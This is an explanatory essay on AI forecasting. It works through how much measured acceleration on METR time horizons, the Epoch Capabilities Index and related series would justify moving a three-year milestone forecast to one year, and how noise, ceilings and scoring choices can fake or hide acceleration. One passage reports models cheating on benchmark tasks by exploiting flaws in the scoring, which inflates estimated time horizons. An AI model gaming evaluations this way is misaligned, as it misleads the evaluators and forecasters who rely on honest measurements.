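# How to judge whether AI progress is speeding up enough to turn a three-year forecast into a one-year forecast

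## What the forecast says and how AI progress is measured

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. They extrapolate measured trends, model what drives those trends, add their own judgement, and revise their estimates as companies release new systems. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in about three years, and then several new systems in a row turn out better than she expected. She can treat the surprise as chance and keep her date, move the date a few months earlier, or move it to about a year from now. Moving it to a year from now is a large revision, and fast progress alone does not justify it, because she was probably already assuming fast progress when she chose three years.

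### The milestone

A milestone is an event that a forecaster tries to date, together with a stated test for whether it has happened. One example is the "automated coder" milestone from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as an AI that can do all the coding work of a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and so replace its whole coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead defines the milestone as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

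No company is likely to face that choice explicitly, so an observer would have to judge it from other signs. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, estimates that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about twentyfold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives his estimate for August 2026 as twofold.

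The automated coder is an early milestone on the project's list. A later one is the "superhuman AI researcher", which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. An automated coder can implement experiments quickly but may lack what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running and to learn from their results. A forecast that the superhuman researcher will arrive within a year therefore implies an automated coder within a year, but the reverse does not hold. People who argue about "timelines" often don't say which milestone they mean. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator Zvi, lists half a dozen possibilities, including a particular capability, an effect on the physical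 world, and the point when humans no longer take part in AI research.

The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A deliberate pause would delay the automated coder, but that delay wouldn't show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

### A forecast is a spread of dates

"Three years away" usually means that the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving within three years. That date is the median of her probability distribution over many possible dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published their distribution for the automated coder on 16 August 2026.

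| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Eli Lifland's forecast is similar to the one in the opening case. His median was a little over three years away, but he gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving within ten months and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Forecasts like this extend much further past the median than before it, because a milestone can slip by decades but cannot arrive earlier than now.

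The median of a forecast and the chance of arrival within a year do not determine each other. Suppose two people both give a median of three years. The first thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any given month, provided it has not arrived already, which implies about a 21% chance in the first year. The second is nearly certain that the work will take between two and four years, and gives the first year almost no chance. Moving the median to one year means raising the first-year chance to 50%. That is a large increase for the first forecaster, and the second would also have to give up the belief that the work will almost certainly take at least two years. Someone who says "this could well happen next year" may therefore have an unchanged three-year median.

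The median and the 10% date can move separately in practice too. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's 10%, 50% and 90% dates in December 2025 were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085. By August 2026, his median had come forward by two and a half years, while his 10% date had hardly moved.

### Time horizon

To tell whether a milestone is approaching faster than expected, a forecaster needs a measure that can be tracked for years. Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) work poorly for this because AI models soon score near the maximum, and researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

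METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got round this by grading every task on how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the method plainly. METR pooled three sets of tasks, mostly from software engineering. The shortest were single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, and the longest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then ran each AI model on the tasks and recorded its successes and failures.

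Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve to that decline. If $t$ is the time that a task takes a person, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off. At $t = h$ the chance of success is exactly one half, and this $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. On the 50% measure GPT-2, from 2019, stood at about two seconds, an early version of GPT-4 at about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the original study, at about fifty minutes.

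A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A curve through those two points gives the model roughly a 71% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model runs, and a five-hour horizon does not mean that the model can be trusted with five hours of work.

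Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters quote a doubling time. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. To forecast a date for the automated coder, they also need the horizon at which coding counts as automated, which nobody can measure in advance. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of that horizon, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. Lifland and colleagues later said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone.

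### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure starts from the benchmarks that already exist and puts their results on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that one number $C_m$ describes the capability of each model $m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

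$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to all the recorded scores.

The comparison works because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that a medium benchmark has difficulty 2. Model A scores 50% on it, so its capability is 2. Model B scores 73%, so its capability is 3. Only B was tested on a harder benchmark, where it scored 50%, so that benchmark has difficulty 3. The formula then gives A an expected score of 27% on the harder benchmark. Chains of such overlaps can connect a model from 2023 to one from 2026 even if no single benchmark suits both.

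The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI, the research institute where several of them work, publishes a regularly updated and rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores about 150. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version, the AECI, which is built on internal benchmarks and also covers models that Anthropic has not released.

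The ECI and the time horizon are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an $R^2$ of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The most capable models had been improving by 0.55 units a year on this scale, which by the paper's conversion multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it about every four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the published ECI equal one doubling of the 80% horizon.

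Because the ECI tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, the time horizon grows exponentially when the ECI rises along a straight line. On a linear axis, that growth curves sharply upward and looks like acceleration, even though the doubling time is constant.

### Four shapes of progress

The rate of progress is how much a measure such as the ECI rises per year. Acceleration is a rise in that rate. A forecaster who sees a surprising result has at least four patterns to consider, shown in the invented series below. In every column, the index rises by 12 points a year until month 0, when it reaches 150. By the five-point rule, that rate equals one doubling of the time horizon every five months.

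| Months later | Steady growth | Level shift | Slope change | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 153 | 157 | 156 | 155 |
| 6 | 156 | 160 | 162 | 161 |
| 12 | 162 | 166 | 174 | 174 |
| 24 | 174 | 178 | 198 | 226 |

Under steady growth, the index keeps climbing at the same rate. A level shift is a one-off jump, here of 4 points soon after month 0. The index then climbs at its old rate, so it reaches each later value four months sooner than it otherwise would. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, here a doubling to 24 points a year. The last column shows superexponential growth, meaning that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Here the first doubling takes three months, and each later one takes a tenth less time than the last.

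At both three and six months, the last three columns are within two points of one another. All of them are clearly above the steady line, so the forecaster can be fairly sure that something has happened, but she can't tell which of the three patterns it was. She may have only a handful of new models to go on by then, and an error of a point or two in each score would hide the differences completely. The patterns differ in how the gap to the old line changes over time. After a level shift, the gap stays at 4 points. After a slope change, it widens evenly, from 3 points at three months to 6 at six months, 12 at twelve months and 24 after two years. Under superexponential growth, it is 2 points at three months, 5 at six months, 12 at twelve months and 52 after two years. The last two patterns therefore give the same reading even at twelve months.

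Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well several curves fit the ECI, METR's time horizon and two other indices. On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit best, one for "reasoning" models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, which is both a level shift and a slope change. But on any single measure, several other faster-than-linear curves fit about as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

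Superexponential growth is the most contested of the four. The AI Futures Project argues for it partly on the grounds that if AI systems one day outperform people at tasks of every length, their time horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve with a fixed doubling time never gets there. A superexponential curve can. The doubling times in the last column add up to thirty months, after which the series has no finite value. AI speeding up AI research could also bend the trend upward, but that is a separate argument. The infinite-horizon argument is a reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but I think it is a weak guide to whether the steepening has begun. METR deliberately leaves superexponential growth out of *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which still predicts near-total automation of AI research in the early 2030s.

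### Why the question is live in late 2026

In November 2026 forecasters who had looked at different data reached opposite views. Lifland and colleagues wrote on 10 November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the growth of the AECI since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam looked at what OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. He estimated that AI models there reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far below what an extrapolation from capability scores would suggest. He also estimated that OpenAI's figure had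 grown much more slowly since June than the forecasts implied. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because METR's conclusion, in the wording that Zvi quotes, concerns "well-specified tasks", while Naam's figures come from the messier work that an automated coder would have to take over.

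## How much acceleration turns three years into one

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have lately improved at 1.9 times their old rate. On its own, that speedup cuts a three-year forecast to about 19 months, not one year.

To get that number, treat the distance to the milestone as a fixed amount of progress: three years' worth at the old rate. If the rate of progress rises to $k$ times the old one and stays there, then

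$$\text{wait} = \frac{3}{k}\ \text{years}$$

A one-year wait therefore requires $k = 3$. The Indian Express quotes a 95% confidence interval (the range that scatter in the data leaves plausible) of 1.5 to 2.8 for the estimate of 1.9. Those limits shorten a three-year wait to 24 months and about 13 months, so even the top of the interval is slightly too low for a one-year forecast.

Each equal increase in the rate of progress saves less time than the one before. Doubling the old rate cuts 18 months from a three-year forecast, and tripling it cuts only six more. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy uses the term "dramatically accelerated progress" for when AI has plausibly made capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. At exactly that threshold, a milestone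 that would take three years at the old rate would still take a year and a half.

A level shift shortens the wait by a fixed amount, which is the time the existing trend would have taken to gain the same number of points. In the invented series above, which rises 12 points a year, the 4-point jump saves only four months. Saving two years would take a 24-point jump, which is more than the gap of about 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI.

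### If the rate keeps rising

The rate may go on climbing during the year. Set the old rate to 1, let the rate today be $r_0$, and let it grow exponentially at $g$ per year. The progress made in one year is the area under that curve, and it has to equal three years of old progress:

$$\int_0^1 r_0 e^{gt}\,dt = r_0\,\frac{e^{g}-1}{g} = 3$$

No simple formula gives $g$, but you can find it quickly by trial and error. If the year starts at the old rate ($r_0 = 1$), $g = 1.5$ gives 2.3 years of progress, $g = 2$ gives 3.2, and $g = 1.904$ gives 3.0. With $g = 1.904$, the rate at the end of the year is $e^{1.904}$, or about 6.7 times the old one. If the year starts at 1.9 times the old rate, the solution is $g = 0.853$, and the rate has to reach about 4.5 times the old one by the end of the year.

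| Rate today (old rate = 1) | Wait if the rate stays there | Rate needed in 12 months for a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36 months | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 24 months | 5.3 |
| 1.9 | 19 months | 4.5 |
| 2.8 | 13 months | 3.2 |
| 3.0 | 12 months | 3.0 |

To fit three years of progress into one, the average rate over the year must be three times the starting rate, whatever path it takes. If the rate rises exponentially, it spends more than half the year below that average, so it has to end well above it. Even if a one-year forecast is correct, only 28% of the progress on this path happens in the first six months.

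Starting from 1.9, the rate has to multiply by about 2.3 within the year to turn three years into one. A constant rate of 1.9 is too slow, but if the rate doubled each year, the wait would be just under 13 months, so compounding acceleration can make a one-year forecast plausible. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence is less than a year away, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Comparing one earlier period with one later period shows only that the rate has risen once, and compounding requires it to keep rising by a similar factor.

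The starting rate is also uncertain because 1.9 is an average over a whole year. If the rate climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 during that year, the forecaster should start from 2.8, and very little further acceleration is needed.

### The same distance in doublings

Forecasters who work with time horizons count doublings instead. Suppose an AI system has an 80% time horizon of about four hours, and the milestone requires a horizon of one working year. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* counts a working month as 167 hours, so a working year is about 2,000 hours. That is about 500 times the current horizon, or about nine doublings, which would take 36 months at four months each.

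Fitting nine doublings into one year would require one every 1.3 months. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which put 80% reliability on month-long tasks four years away. He calculated that reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require an average doubling time of 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. That pace is less than twice as fast as he expected, while turning three years into one would require doublings three times as fast as expected.

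The date also moves earlier if the forecaster decides that the milestone needs a shorter horizon than she thought. At the old pace, the system's horizon doubles only three times in one year, so the requirement would have to fall by the other six doublings. That is a factor of $2^6 = 64$, from a working year to about 31 hours, or four working days. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of work to one, which removed only about 1.6 doublings. At his four-month doubling time, that brings the date forward by a little over six months.

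### When each doubling is shorter than the last

For superexponential growth, let the first doubling take $T$ months and each later one take $d$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$S = T + Td + Td^2 + \dots + Td^{\,n-1}$$

Multiply both sides by $d$ and subtract the result from the original. Everything on the right cancels except the first term and the last, leaving $S - dS = T - Td^{\,n}$, so

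$$S = T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

With $T = 4$ and $n = 9$, the doublings take 12 months in total if $d \approx 0.68$, meaning each takes about 32% less time than the last. The first would take four months, the second 2.7 months and the ninth about five days.

As $n$ grows, $d^{\,n}$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $T/(1-d)$, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The table lists the waits in months when the first doubling takes four months.

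| Each doubling shorter by | 9 doublings | 18 doublings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 72 | none |
| 5% | 30 | 48 | 80 |
| 8% | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| 10% | 25 | 34 | 40 |
| 20% | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 32% | 12 | 12 | 12.5 |

The limit is inversely proportional to the percentage, so when the percentage is small, a slight change in it changes the limit a lot. Raising the percentage from 5% to 10% halves the limit, from 80 months to 40. The required horizon also starts to matter less. At 10%, going from nine doublings to 18 makes the required horizon 512 times longer but adds less than ten months to the wait.

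*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, raised this problem with the original AI 2027 forecast. In the forecast's superexponential version, the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reached infinity after 45 months. Even a system that started with a time horizon of one nanosecond and needed to reach a trillion years would have done so before the end of 2029. The forecasters also fixed the reduction at 10% and did not model uncertainty about it.

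The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve by tying the doubling time to the length of the tasks. A less capable system is at an earlier, slower part of the curve, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This resolves the nanosecond example, but the forecast remains just as sensitive to the percentage.

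Past data cannot determine the percentage either. titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's time horizons, and both matched the data closely. In one, each doubling took about 8% less time than the one before, which gave an infinite horizon by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months for the same year.

### Whether long tasks get easier to extend

The data give little support to the idea that each doubling of task length will take less time than the last, so the case for it rests mainly on an argument about skills. People carry out a long project by splitting it into parts and attempting them one at a time, trying again or changing the plan when an attempt fails. The AI Futures Project argues that the skills this requires, such as planning and noticing mistakes, matter more as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised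 knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and self-correction. Specialised knowledge has to be acquired field by field, but better planning helps with every long task, so the later doublings should come more easily. Todd similarly argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that once AI can plan and correct errors well enough for multi-week tasks, it should manage multi-month tasks too.

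One of Todd's readers objected that people don't work this way. A junior software developer may become good at delivering a major feature over several weeks with little supervision. By Todd's logic, that developer should be about as good as a senior colleague at guiding a million-line project over several years, which is plainly false. titotal similarly argues that an amateur with tutorials can do many week-long jobs, but a year-long job tends to need someone with years of experience in the field. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

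The developer example is a good reason to doubt that skill at multi-week tasks is enough for multi-year tasks, though skills may still carry over from tasks of some greater length. Greenblatt takes roughly this middle position in the Redwood Research post. He thinks people use the same skills on tasks of a few months as on tasks of a few years, but that the skills for a day or a week of work are not enough for several months of it. He expects AI systems to reach that point at longer task lengths than people do. He gave a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings come twice as fast on average before AI reached 80% reliability on month-long tasks, and he put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%.

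Eli Lifland, defending the superexponential curve for the AI Futures Project, guesses that the effect becomes substantial not much earlier, somewhere between tasks of weeks and tasks of months. He compared the difficulty of going from one hour to four hours with that of going from one week to four weeks, and his answers implied that each doubling of task length was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 30%. The project settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fits the historical data badly. These percentages describe how much less growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) each doubling needs, so they apply to calendar time only while effective compute grows at a steady pace.

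In the nine-doubling example, the system starts at four hours and needs 5.4 doublings to reach one working month. If each of those doublings takes four months, almost 22 months pass before the steepening begins. Even if it begins at tasks of one working week, more than 13 months pass first, so the milestone would be more than a year away even if all later doublings took no time. For a system that starts at four hours, then, superexponential growth of the kind Lifland describes cannot turn three years into one unless something else, such as faster research, also shortens the early doublings.

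The AI Futures Project's other argument, from infinite time horizons, depends partly on the project's definition of success, which requires an AI system to finish as quickly as a person would and gives it more computing power for longer tasks. Under that definition, a system that plans better than people might succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length. The argument is about the long run, and in late 2025 the project itself regarded the recent speed-up in time horizons as weak evidence for a superexponential curve.

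### Acceleration the forecaster had already assumed

The formula $3/k$ holds only if the forecaster got her three years by projecting the old rate, and many forecasters have already allowed for acceleration. titotal found that even the "exponential" version of the original AI 2027 model grew faster than exponentially, because the code for every version made research speed up as AI improved. The superexponential version added this speed-up to doubling times that were already shrinking. A forecaster who takes a date from such a model, then divides her wait by how much she sees AI speeding up research, counts the same effect twice.

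The error can be large. Suppose she chose three years because she expected the rate to climb steadily from 1 today to 2 at the end. The distance to her milestone is then $\int_0^3 2^{t/3}\,dt$, or about 4.3 years of progress at the old rate. If she learns that the rate is already 1.9 and expects it to stay there, her wait is 27 months, not the 19 she would get by dividing three years by 1.9. If she expects the rate to keep climbing from 1.9, doubling every three years as she originally assumed, her wait is 22 months.

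Even a small speed-up already assumed in the forecast affects the result. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A three-year forecast that assumed a constant speed-up of 1.3 times covers 3.9 years of progress at the old rate, which would take about 25 months at 1.9 times that rate.

Lifland and colleagues avoided this mistake in November 2026. They worked out from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and compared that with the speed-up the AI 2027 scenario had assumed for each date. The comparison put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario, whereas dividing 36 months by 1.7 would have suggested a saving of 15 months. They had to move their own forecasts by more than five months, because in August they had judged that progress was running at only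 about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

The choice of trend can also cause double counting. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI systems will be able to do month-long software tasks by the end of 2029 if horizons double every seven months, and by the end of 2027 if they double every four. Someone who chose the 2027 date has already assumed the faster trend, so another year of four-month doublings should make her more confident in that date but is no reason to move it earlier.

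### Time that has already passed

A forecast of "three years away" also goes out of date. If it was made in October 2025, it points to October 2028, and by October 2026 only two years remain even if the forecaster has learned nothing. If progress ran at 1.9 times the assumed rate during that year, 1.9 of the three years of expected progress are done, and the remaining 1.1 will take seven months at the same rate. A forecaster who instead starts the three years from October 2026 gets 19 months.

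Comparing forecast dates avoids the confusion. In the AI Futures Project's update of 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, about 27 months away. On 16 August it was November 2027, about 15 months away. The wait was a year shorter. About four and a half months of that was time passing, and the other seven and a half came from Kokotajlo moving his forecast earlier.

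## Choosing measurements and knowing their faults

The forecaster divides the new rate of progress by the old one to work out how far to move her date. She can calculate that ratio from several published series, but each has faults that can create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

| Series | Who publishes it | What it tracks | Main source of noise | How it can mislead about acceleration |
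|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR | Length of software and research tasks a model completes alone | Very few long tasks | Estimates become unstable near the longest tasks |
| ECI | Epoch AI | Scores on many benchmarks | Most models take only some of the tests | New benchmarks can stretch or shrink the units |
| AECI | Anthropic | Scores on Anthropic's internal benchmarks | Few models, all from one company | A company that is catching up appears to accelerate |
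| Revenue | Companies and the press | What customers pay | Prices and shortages of computing power | The total bends upward when a fast-growing company gains share |
| Self-reported uplift | Companies and survey researchers | How much faster staff believe they work | Quick guesses by a few people | Beliefs can be wrong even about the direction |
| Success on real work | OpenAI and Google | Tasks that staff hand to AI agents | Estimated task lengths and outcomes | Staff change what they delegate |

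### How noisy the time horizon is

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. That is twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier, so progress seemed to have accelerated sharply. But David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, and the bottom is below the estimate for GPT-5.2.

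The interval is wide because METR has few tasks long enough that such a model fails them. Of the 170 tasks in its original set, 66 were single steps, 97 took between about a minute and 30 hours, and only seven were long research problems. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. Going from 8 to 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, so a single task can account for five months of apparent progress.

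Some of this error cancels when METR compares two models, because both attempt the same tasks. A task that is harder than its human time suggests lowers both models' horizons. Less of the error cancels for a model that sets a new record, because its horizon depends mostly on tasks that nearly all earlier models failed.

In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. The correction equals only about one month of progress for Opus 4.6. It mattered for judging acceleration because the error had inflated the estimates for the newest models, which makes a steady trend appear to bend upward.

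Claude Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by about two months. METR gave its 50% horizon only as "at least 16 hours", because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The 80% horizon is shorter and therefore easier to measure. Todd had calculated from Anthropic's own index that it should be about six hours, and named this in advance as a key test of whether progress was accelerating. The chart that Naam reproduces in *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts it at four hours. That is below Todd's prediction but four times the one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6, or two doublings in two months, so this one model isn't enough to show whether progress was accelerating.

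### What happens near the ceiling

An ordinary benchmark has a maximum score, which hides progress as models approach it. Lee's example is MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model would score little above 93%. The gains would have shrunk even if the models had been improving faster than ever.

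A time horizon can do the opposite, because METR's curve converts a success rate into a length of task. Take a model that succeeds on a share $p$ of tasks that each take a person $t$ hours. Solving the curve for the 50% horizon gives

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The two published horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are ten 16-hour tasks, and only these affect the estimate. METR fits all its tasks together, so its real estimates move less than the ones in this example, but in the same way.

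| Tasks solved out of ten | 50% horizon in hours | Doublings gained from the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | – |
| 6 | 31 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 66 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 161 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 623 | 2.0 |
| 10 | no upper limit | – |

Each row adds one solved task, but the horizon grows by a larger factor each time. A lucky success on the ninth task adds two doublings, or eight months of apparent progress. The test can also hide a real acceleration. If two of the ten tasks contain errors that make them impossible, even the most capable models can solve only eight.

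Cheating makes the problem worse, because METR has to decide how to count a run in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on that decision, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model in the invented test solves six of the ten tasks honestly, cheats on two and fails two. The horizon is 31 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 100 hours if it leaves out the two runs, and 161 hours if it counts them as successes. A forecaster who compares an old model scored one way with a new model scored another could find more than two doublings that come only from the change in scoring.

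METR can raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, but it pays the people who time them at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of work to take part. Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) calculates that on the new set, horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post also notes that METR's estimates of recent progress became much faster with the new set, so a forecaster shouldn't combine results from the two sets and mistake the change of tasks for acceleration.

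### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the time horizon reveals almost nothing of substance, even in the range where METR has plenty of tasks. Part of his case comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Software can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The models don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and they rarely need to save a scarce resource. A single mistake seldom ruins the result, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it. METR also rated the tasks that take a person at least a minute on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

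His other objections concern HCAST, the set that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, so a model may have seen the answers in training. METR recruited the people it timed on the tasks mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. It paid by the hour, so people who worked slowly earned more, but it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly.

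These are serious problems for judging whether a "five-hour" task really takes a typical programmer five hours, but they matter less for judging whether progress is accelerating. If hourly pay made everyone take twice as long, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, in 2023 and in 2026 alike, and the doubling time would be unchanged. An error would create a false acceleration only if it grew as models improved. That could happen if people dawdled only on the longest tasks, or if newer models had memorised more of the answers. Witkin gives good reasons to worry about both, but no evidence that either changed the trend.

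The choice of success rate is another weak point. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe. METR's measurements therefore don't cover milestones that require near-perfect reliability.

METR responded to several of these limits on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on evaluations of public models using tasks more relevant to AI research, and warn in their title that the models are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the new tasks as more open-ended and much longer.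 METR estimated how long the tasks would take a person, which avoids paying for weeks of work but adds another source of error.

Some abilities continued to improve exponentially on the new tasks, but the models did worse where the work required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of broad claims about benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. What these results mean for a forecaster depends on the milestone she is forecasting. Software can check most of what an automated coder writes, but a superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, which may lag well behind the trend on checkable tasks.

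### Units that can create an acceleration

The ECI does not depend on one set of tasks, but its units are partly a matter of choice. Nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 represents as much improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

For example, on an invented benchmark, the best model scores 50% in the first quarter of a year, then 73%, 88% and 95% in the next three. The ECI uses an S-shaped curve called the logistic to turn scores into capability, but statisticians also use S-shaped curves that are steeper near the top or bottom. The table shows how much capability the best model gains each quarter under three such curves.

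| Rise in score | Logistic | Steeper near the top (complementary log-log) | Steeper near the bottom (log-log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

The same four scores can show steady progress, a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on the curve, and there is no separate measurement of capability to show which curve is right. A different curve would probably change the gaps between neighbouring models on the ECI more than the broad trend, because the index combines dozens of overlapping benchmarks.

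The changing mix of benchmarks is a bigger worry. Researchers design new tests to separate the models available at the time, and since 2024 many of these tests have required long chains of reasoning, which magnify small improvements. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes a 50-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time, though its score on one-step questions would rise by only one point. Steady improvement can therefore look like acceleration when an index moves from short questions to long problems.

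The time horizon has a similar join, because METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. Both the ECI and the time horizon steepened in 2024, around the time that the best models moved from the easier tests to the harder ones. Companies also introduced reasoning models that year, so the acceleration may be real. But the joins could have made both measures steepen, and the ECI closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon anyway, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

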